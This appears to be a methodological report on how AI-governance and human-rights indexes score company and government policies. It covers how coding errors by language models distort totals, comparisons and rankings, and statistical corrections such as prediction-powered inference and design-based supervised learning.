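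The researchers publish every score with its justification, so readers can check the work. The article gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because three companies scored 66.7%, eleven scored 0, and the other two can have met at most one of the three indicators, which makes 16.7% the highest possible average.

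### Indexes that score the same subjects again

Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) covers more than 300 aspects of company policies on governance, free expression and privacy. It scores 14 companies, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) says its own staff and a partner organisation, Open MIC, did the research. The project was part of the Alliance at the time and is now independent.

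Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) uses the same indicators and method as in 2022 and compares companies only on questions asked in both years. This avoids much of the problem of changing standards, although the team reassessed a few items. The team also separates scores from ranks, since ByteDance joining the index and Yahoo leaving it could change a company's rank even if its policies stayed the same.

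Ten of the 13 companies assessed in both years improved, while X, Apple and the Russian network VK declined. Ranking Digital Rights' press release, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025), describes the companies as stagnating. Both can be true if the gains were small, but the headline doesn't mention that most scores rose.

Scoring governments is harder for a small team because the documents are in many languages. The Global Index on Responsible AI therefore hires local researchers. Regional organisations supervised them for the first edition. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes how LIRNEasia oversaw researchers in 15 Asian countries and evaluated their completed questionnaires. For the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind the index, chose its researchers, coordinators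 and reviewers from more than 1,000 applicants and trained about 150 country researchers.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives index results for 135 countries, where one local expert per country collected the evidence. Local experts can read the documents and know where to look for them, but with only one per country, differences between countries' scores may come from differences between the experts. V-Dem can adjust for harsh and lenient experts partly because several people answer each question. The index's reviewers who see many countries will catch some of the inconsistency, but measuring it would require second coders to score some countries independently. A language model could be an extra coder for all 135 countries because it would have the same biases in each, though it may read some languages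 less well than others.

The second edition scores the existence of a law or policy separately from evidence that the government is carrying it out. The researchers found such evidence in 55% of the cases where a framework was in place, and in 45% of those in the Global South. On children's rights, 55 countries had a framework and 27 showed signs of implementing it. Some governments may act without publishing much about it, which could explain part of the shortfall and part of the gap between richer and poorer countries.

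The Center also reports that the average number of topics covered by national frameworks in the Global South rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between editions. It revised its measurement framework in the meantime, so part of the rise could come from the new indicators unless the Center adjusted for them. It planned to release all the evidence as open data, which would let outside researchers rescore both editions under one set of rules.

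### A language model as the coder

The AI Company Data Initiative gives most of the reading to a model. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, built it with UNESCO around UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reports the first results, for 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The coding works like this:

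1. The team collects each company's public documents, such as annual reports, web pages on responsible AI and privacy policies.
2. A language model reads them and fills in a survey. It may fill in a field only if the documents contain the information explicitly and clearly.
3. If an answer would need interpretation or inference, the model puts the material in a separate field called "More Details". The analysis counts such answers as "insufficient information".
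4. People spot-check at least 10% of the sample.
5. Each company may review its entries, confirm them and add to them.

Suppose the survey asks whether a company carries out privacy assessments of its AI systems. The imaginary company's promise to assess privacy risks "where appropriate" doesn't show that it has carried out any, so the model should leave the field empty and copy the sentence into "More Details". An investor who opens "More Details" will see the promise, but the published percentages won't include it.

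If the model follows this explicit-evidence rule, its mistakes across the project's 100,000 data points should mostly be omissions, and the published percentages will be minimums. But models in other studies have tended to find too much, and telling a model to be strict doesn't guarantee that it will be. The spot checks should show whether the instruction worked, but the Foundation and UNESCO don't give an error rate in their methodology or name the model.

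A 10% check is also too small for the rarest answers. Only 0.8% of the companies, about 24, report an external advisory board on AI ethics, so a random tenth of the sample would contain about two of them. The methodology leaves unclear whether the reviewers searched the documents for statements the model had missed or only checked the answers it had filled in.

Company review helps correct wrong "no" codes, because companies know where their own policies are. It is much less useful for wrong "yes" codes, since few companies will report an error that raises their score. Companies that take part may therefore score higher than companies with identical policies that don't. Their answers also add information that isn't in the published documents, so the data no longer measure the documents alone. A project that scores commitments could avoid both problems by asking companies to cite a public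 document and by marking every entry that changed after review.

### Reporting nothing and doing nothing

Fowler, the Foundation's director of responsible business, summarizes the results in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* and words several findings more strongly than the data support.

| Topic | What the project found | Fowler's wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI impact assessments | 72% of companies do not report any | 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments" |
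| Protecting workers from harm by AI | 14% show evidence of a policy | "Only 14% of companies have policies" |
| Complaints by employees about AI | 2.3% show evidence of a dedicated mechanism | Harmed workers have "almost nowhere" to turn |

The model looked for statements in public documents, and 836 of the 2,972 companies (28%) reported at least one kind of impact assessment. The other 72% may have done none, or may have done some without publishing them. The Foundation and UNESCO write in the full report that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". Fowler's article includes a similar caution about worker policies, but not about impact assessments.

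The two groups probably differ, because EU data protection law requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data but doesn't require them to publish the assessments. About 800 of the companies in the sample are European, and many of those that use AI on personal data have probably carried out assessments that no public document mentions.

The summary also gives one of the percentages a different base. According to Fowler, 18% of the companies that conduct some form of impact assessment reported one on data protection. The full report mostly presents the 18% as a share of all companies, although the layout of its key statistics is ambiguous. The base makes a large difference for human rights impact assessments, where the reported 7% would be about 208 companies out of the whole sample but only about 59 out of the 836 that conduct some form of assessment.

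The other figures show that the 7% is a share of all 2,972 companies, not of the 836. The report gives percentages for five kinds of assessment: data protection (18%), privacy (14%), environmental (11%), human rights (7%) and ethical (5%). They add up to 55%. If they were shares of the 836 companies, at least 45% of those companies would have reported only some other kind of assessment, although data protection and privacy are supposed to be the most common kinds. This problem doesn't arise if they are shares of all 2,972 companies, so about 208 companies reported a human rights impact assessment.

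Human-coded projects can also be tempted to present what companies disclose as what they do. In the headline of a 2026 publication, the World Benchmarking Alliance wrote that, among the world's most influential companies, fewer than 10% "assess human rights risks in supply chains". If coders worked only from public documents, as they do for the core indicators, they found that fewer than 10% of the companies published evidence of assessing those risks.

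A language model can worsen the confusion between "do not report" and "do not conduct", because it may return "no" both when a policy rules something out and when the policy doesn't mention it. A codebook can prevent this with separate codes for "the text says yes", "the text says no" and "the text does not mention it". Press releases should then follow the codes, even though "do not report" is less striking than "do not conduct".

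### Principles without published assessments

The World Benchmarking Alliance's work on technology companies shows how far a score for words can differ from a score for disclosed practice. One of the 12 indicators in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) covers ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives these results for 200 companies:

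| What the company has published | Companies |
|---|---|
| AI principles | 77 |
| AI principles that include respect for human rights | 41 |
| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI | 0 |

If a scorecard gave a point for publishing AI principles, 77 of the companies (38%) would earn it. If the principles also had to mention human rights, nearly half of those companies would lose the point. If the scorecard required a comprehensive impact assessment, every company would score 0. All three criteria could appear in a codebook as "human rights commitment", and a reader who saw only the score couldn't tell which one the project had used.

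The zero depends on a strict rule. Some companies claimed to carry out human rights impact assessments, but they rarely disclosed which AI systems these covered, who might be affected or what the assessments found. Microsoft came closest to scoring, having commissioned an assessment of technologies it licenses to law enforcement. The Alliance had strengthened its criteria, and Microsoft might have earned the point under a looser rule.

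In its announcement of the 2026 results, the Alliance shortens this to the claim that none of the companies "disclose their human rights impact assessment results". That is slightly different, because a company might publish some results without showing that the assessment was comprehensive. The Microsoft case is close to an example.

The difference in rules probably explains much of the contrast with the AI Company Data Initiative, where about 7% of companies report a human rights impact assessment. A company that writes "we conduct human rights impact assessments of our AI systems" and publishes nothing more would count in that 7% but fail the Alliance's test. The samples differ too, but one project could find 208 companies and the other none without coders in either project making a mistake.

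None of these figures measures how a company's AI affects people. Spotify, Uber and the chipmaker TSMC had no public AI principles, which doesn't show that they treat people worse than the 77 companies that did. A company could also publish a thorough assessment and ignore its findings. The Alliance found a similar gap in the full Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which also scores practices. Companies set human rights expectations for their suppliers but don't give them the support they need to meet those expectations.

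A project that works only from policy texts can't close that gap, but it can avoid hiding it by publishing separate codes for each right. These could record whether the company promises to assess its effects on that right, whether it says it has done so, and whether it has published an assessment. A language model could fill in all three, with a quotation for each of the first two and a link to the assessment for the third.

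## How coding errors change a study's conclusions

Most published findings from coded policies are totals or comparisons, such as the share of companies that promise remedy or the gap between two regions. Even when a model codes nine policies in ten correctly, the total is often far off and the comparison can be wrong.

### From 90% accuracy to a wrong result

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI policies (10%) contain a commitment to remedy. A model finds 90% of these commitments and correctly codes 90% of the other policies as "no". It marks 90 policies that have the commitment and 90 that don't, so it reports 18%, almost twice the true share. The general formula is

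reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

where p is the true share, s is the share of real commitments that the model finds and c is the share of the other policies that it correctly rejects. Most of the damage comes from the commitment being rare. If half of the policies contained it, the model's misses and false alarms would cancel out and it would report exactly 50%.

If s and c are the same everywhere, comparisons still show the correct direction of a difference. When the true share rises from 10% to 20%, the reported share rises from 18% to 26%, so the study understates a real increase.

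Now suppose that policies in a second region use more rights language than those in the first. The model correctly rejects 95% of the policies without a commitment in the first region but only 85% in the second. Its accuracy across the two regions is 90%, but it puts the share of policies with a commitment at 13.5% in the first and 22.5% in the second, when the true share is 10% in both. With 500 policies from each region, this difference would be highly significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.0002), and coding more policies would make the false finding look even more certain.

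Correcting for the model's average error rates makes the false gap bigger here. Solving the formula for p with s and c both at 90% changes the reported shares to 4.4% and 15.6%.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the same condition for a medical study in which a model detects side effects in patients' records. The error rate has to be the same for treated and untreated patients, and for short and long hospital stays. Because models make different errors, the estimated effect also depends on the choice of model. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even 95% accuracy does not protect a study's conclusions if the errors are related to the variables under study.

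Two coders with the same accuracy can also produce different totals. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants, one on 25,974 labels from GPT-5.2 and the other on 3,800 human labels. The classifiers' F1 scores were similar, but the one trained on GPT-5.2's labels marked more texts as hostile than the human labelers did, mostly in discussions where hostility is hard to tell from criticism of policy.

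### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding errors change a study's conclusion. The paper uses "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. The term comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

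Researchers took 37 coding tasks from 21 published data sets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about them, each comparing how common a category is in two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, then repeated the test with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels created, hid or reversed a statistically significant difference.

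| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| **Found a difference where the human labels showed none** | 26% | 26% |
| **Missed a difference that the human labels showed** | 32% | 59% |
| **Found a significant difference in the opposite direction** | 4% | 16% |
| **Overall risk of a wrong conclusion** | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels had a risk of 53%, so the smallest model was hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, but even when it found a real difference, its estimate of the size was within 10% of the human estimate only 2.7% of the time.

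Coding accuracy explained little of the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. On one task, a combination of model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Conclusions were least reliable when the result was close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

A dishonest researcher could distort the results much more by trying many models and prompts and reporting only the combination that gave the desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Some of this is expected with up to 126 combinations to try per task, but the risk was still high among the seven best models, where 70% of the non-existent differences could be made to look real.

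These rates probably overstate the danger for a careful project in some ways. Just over half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts automatically, such as by length or keyword, rather than from information about their authors. A conclusion also counted as wrong even if the p-value only moved from just below 0.05 to just above it. Baumann and colleagues found that the human and model estimates clearly differed in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. In the rest, the difference could have been due to chance.

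Removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed also made the test easier for the models, because those texts are the hardest for them. It also weakens the researchers' finding that human agreement on a task doesn't predict the risk, because after the removal, agreement was perfect on all but five of the tasks where they could measure it.

Averaged over many tasks, differences in prompt style, such as whether the prompt included worked examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation the researchers could explain. On a single task, though, the prompt can matter a great deal. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Mistral coded texts for their stance on abortion. It put the share opposed to abortion at 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety and at 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, though either prompt would have been easy to defend in a methods section.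 The human labels put the share at 67.5%.

### Newer models and a proposed safeguard

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three political data sets. They used one to test whether Republican members of the US Congress post more uncivil tweets than Democrats. With human labels, the estimated effect of being Republican was negative. With model labels, it was positive for all ten combinations of model and prompt, and statistically significant for eight. The effect did not change sign in the other two data sets, where the best models came close to the human result and others overstated it.

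A majority vote among the language models wouldn't have solved the problem with the tweets, because the models often got the same tweets wrong. When at least one of two models got a tweet wrong, both did 52% of the time on average. That figure would have been about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the researchers trained on the hand-coded tweets, made different mistakes and nearly matched the human estimate.

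*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard against deliberate p-hacking. Researchers publish the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompt to that model.

One study tested whether switching to another model removes a false result, using two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which the researchers assumed to be zero. The second was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which is true of about half of people. Across 20 models, switching to the next one removed the false result in about 73% of cases on each task. When the researchers then followed their own procedure, six of seven false results disappeared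 on the first new model.

Some of the false results on the food task may have been noise. The researchers counted a result as hacked if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which would happen about 31% of the time by chance. The procedure also does not address errors that old and new models share, such as reading "we support the aims of the Universal Declaration" as a promise. Its main use in policy scoring would be to stop a project from adjusting a prompt until a favoured company or region ranks first.

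### Correcting the total with hand-coded documents

To remove a shared error, a project needs information from outside the models, which usually means a random sample of documents that people have coded. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improve a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small hand-coded sample with a large number of model codes. For a simple share, the estimate is

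estimate = h + w × (m_rest − m_sample)

Here h is the share of the hand-coded sample that people coded "yes", m_sample is the share of the same documents that the model coded "yes", and m_rest is the share of the remaining documents that the model coded "yes". The weight w sets how much the model's codes count. At w = 0 the estimate uses only the hand coding, and at w = 1 it is m_rest plus the average correction, h − m_sample.

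In the example with 1,200 policies, the model codes all of them and people code a random 200. Suppose people find a remedy commitment in 21 of the 200 (10.5%), while the model marks one in 38 of the same 200 (19%) and in 180 of the other 1,000 (18%). Hand coding alone gives 10.5%. The full correction gives 18 + 10.5 − 19 = 9.5%. With a weight of 0.41 on the difference between the model's two rates, the estimate is 10.5 + 0.41 × (18 − 19) = 10.1%.

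All three methods are right on average, so the choice between them depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. It depends on these quantities:

- The human codes have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- The model's codes have a variance of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476.
- Both coders say "yes" to 9% of policies, so the covariance between their codes is 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.072.
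- The difference between the two codes has a variance of 0.09 + 0.1476 − 2 × 0.072 = 0.0936.

The best weight is the covariance divided by the variance of the model's codes, with an adjustment for the sizes of the two groups:

w = 0.072 / (0.1476 × (1 + 200/1,000)) ≈ 0.41

| Method | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding alone (w = 0) | √(0.09/200) | 2.1 points |
| Full correction (w = 1) | √(0.0936/200 + 0.1476/1,000) | 2.5 points |
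| Best weight (w ≈ 0.41) | √((0.09 − 0.072²/(0.1476 × 1.2))/200) | 1.7 points |

The full correction is worse than hand coding alone because it counts every "yes" from the model as a whole commitment, although only half of them are correct, and this adds more noise than information. According to *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), the full correction beats hand coding in a large collection only if the difference between human and model codes has a lower variance than the human codes. Here its variance is slightly higher (0.0936 against 0.09).

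With the best weight, the standard error is about the same as if people had coded 296 policies by hand. The model's codes are therefore worth about 96 extra hand-coded documents, which is useful but much less than 1,000. Coding 100,000 more policies with the same model would barely help, because the standard error could fall only to about 1.66 points. A model that correctly rejected 98% of the policies without a commitment would help more. The standard error would then be about 1.3 points, equivalent to adding some 300 hand-coded documents.

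Researchers don't know the best weight beforehand, so they estimate it from the hand-coded sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the study's estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. A poor weight therefore only makes the estimate less precise.

### Correcting a comparison

Applying the same correction to both regions does not remove the false 9-point gap between them. The model's figure is 8 points too high on average, and subtracting 8 points from each region's reported share gives 5.5% and 14.5%.

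Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, solve this with design-based supervised learning, which corrects each document's value before the comparison. The researcher first uses the hand-coded documents to train a program that predicts the human code from the model's code and other information about the document. Each document then gets the value

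ỹ = g + (R/π) × (y − g)

where g is the predicted human code, y is the actual human code, R is 1 if a person coded the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the document was chosen for hand coding. The researcher uses the values of ỹ in place of the codes in whatever analysis follows, such as an average for each region or a regression. To avoid a subtle bias, the program that makes the prediction for a document must not have trained on that document.

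In the example, π is 200/1,200, or one sixth. About half of the policies that the model marks "yes" are real commitments, so g is 0.5 for each policy marked "yes". If nobody hand-coded the policy, its value stays at 0.5. If a person coded it "yes", its value is 0.5 + 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.5, and if a person coded it "no", its value is −2.5. Values like 3.5 and −2.5 make no sense as scores for single policies, but the average of all the values is right because each hand-coded policy stands in for six. The average is also right within each region, even if the predictions ignore region, because the hand-coded policies from that region correct them.

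Suppose people code 100 of each region's 600 policies, and the researcher weights the model's codes optimally within each region. The false gap disappears, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends almost 7 points either way. The researcher would probably not detect a real gap of 4 points.

Egami and colleagues tested the correction method on 17 existing data sets, hand-coding 100 texts in each. In a data set about misinformation, the language model's labels were 78% accurate. The uncorrected estimate of how common misinformation was had a bias of 9 points, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. After correction, the bias was almost zero and the interval contained the true value 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand coding alone. In a data set about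 toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction was hardly better than hand coding alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

These methods depend on how people choose the documents and not on how good the model is:

- Every document must have a known chance above zero of being hand-coded. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that coding the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest documents for convenience breaks the correction. A project may deliberately code more policies from one region, but it has to record the probabilities and use them.
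- The hand-coded documents must come from the same collection as the rest. A sample of policies from 2026 can't correct the model's codes for policies from 2030.
- The human codes must be right, or at least be what the project wants to measure.

### Is correction better than hand coding alone?

In theory, a well-weighted correction should be at least as precise as hand coding alone when the sample is large enough, but tests on real data are less encouraging. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels. With 100 human labels alone, researchers found a difference where none existed about 10% of the time, compared with 30% or more when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections also reduced these false findings, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. On average,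 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%.

The precision of a corrected estimate depends on the language model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera imagined a researcher who hand-codes a random tenth of the tweets. With hand coding alone, the 95% confidence interval for the party effect was 0.25 wide. When the hand-coded tweets were used to correct a language model's labels, the interval was 0.30 wide with the best model and 0.46 with the worst, so adding either model's labels made the estimate less precise. Combining three open-weight models before the correction gave an interval about as wide as hand coding alone. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) is more favourable to correction. It found that design-based supervised learning had a smaller error than prediction-powered inference or expert labels alone in most cases, but was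 occasionally unstable for reasons the researchers could not identify.

A scoring project can calculate both estimates from the same hand-coded sample and publish the one it chose in advance. If the collection has only a few hundred policies, people may as well code them all. The correction is more useful for thousands of documents and for commitments a model recognises well.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, offer an alternative for researchers who have no human labels. Their method combines three or more imperfect coders, such as different language models, and estimates each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that the coders' errors are independent given the true label and observed features of the text, such as its length and style. All the models can therefore make more errors on long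 texts without violating the assumption. But if every model miscodes the same vague promise for a reason those features don't capture, their agreement will look like accuracy. Egami and Shin provide checks for this assumption. Given how often language models made the same mistakes on the tweets, a project on policy wording should prefer a hand-coded sample if it can afford one.

### Errors in the human codes

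Correction moves the result towards what the human coders would have found, including their mistakes. If the coders overlook a fifth of the remedy commitments and never record a false one, the corrected estimate will settle around 8% instead of the true 10%, and its confidence interval won't account for the missing 2 points.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to human coders who make errors. Two people code each document in the sample, and an expert decides the final code for some of those documents. The method uses the expert's codes to correct the coders' codes, then uses the corrected codes to correct the model's. In tests, this cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the documents the expert had seen.

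Many projects send an expert only the documents on which the two coders disagree. The method doesn't allow this, because nobody would then check for mistakes that both coders made. The expert can review most of the disagreements but must also review a random sample of the agreements.

The expert's decision is not necessarily correct either. Chew and Williams define the target as the label that the project's own procedure would assign. If that procedure accepts promises qualified by "where appropriate", the corrected share will include promises that another project would reject. The target can also change over time, so a trend built from separate yearly samples can still reflect the changing standard that Fariss describes.

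### Why a corrected average doesn't correct a ranking

A hand-coded sample can show that half of the model's "yes" codes are wrong without identifying which ones. Even after correcting the overall share to 10%, each "yes" for remedy still has about an even chance of being right. Egami and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, which is meant to explain patterns across documents, not to classify each one.

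Small coding errors can change how companies rank. Suppose a scorecard has 30 yes-or-no indicators and the model codes each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If one company truly meets 16 indicators and another meets 15, the model will put the wrong company ahead about 29% of the time and report a tie about 16% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that tends to count vague promises as meeting an indicator will give extra points on many indicators to the company that writes most vaguely. Adding indicators won't average out that kind of error.

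| Claim | What the project needs |
|---|---|
| "10% of policies promise remedy" | A random hand-coded sample of all the policies |
| "Region A promises remedy more often than region B" | Enough hand-coded policies from each region |
| "The share has risen since 2020" | Hand-coded policies from each year, all coded under the same rules |
| "Company X promises remedy" | A person who has checked company X's documents |
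| "Company X ranks above company Y" | Human checks on both companies' codes, and a gap larger than the remaining disagreement between coders |

People can check every code in a small scorecard, such as the comparison of 16 AI companies with their White House commitments, but this is much harder for the nearly 3,000 companies in the AI Company Data Initiative. A project of that size could have people check a random sample and use the results to correct its published averages for sectors and countries. It could also show each company's answers with the supporting quotations, without ranking the companies.
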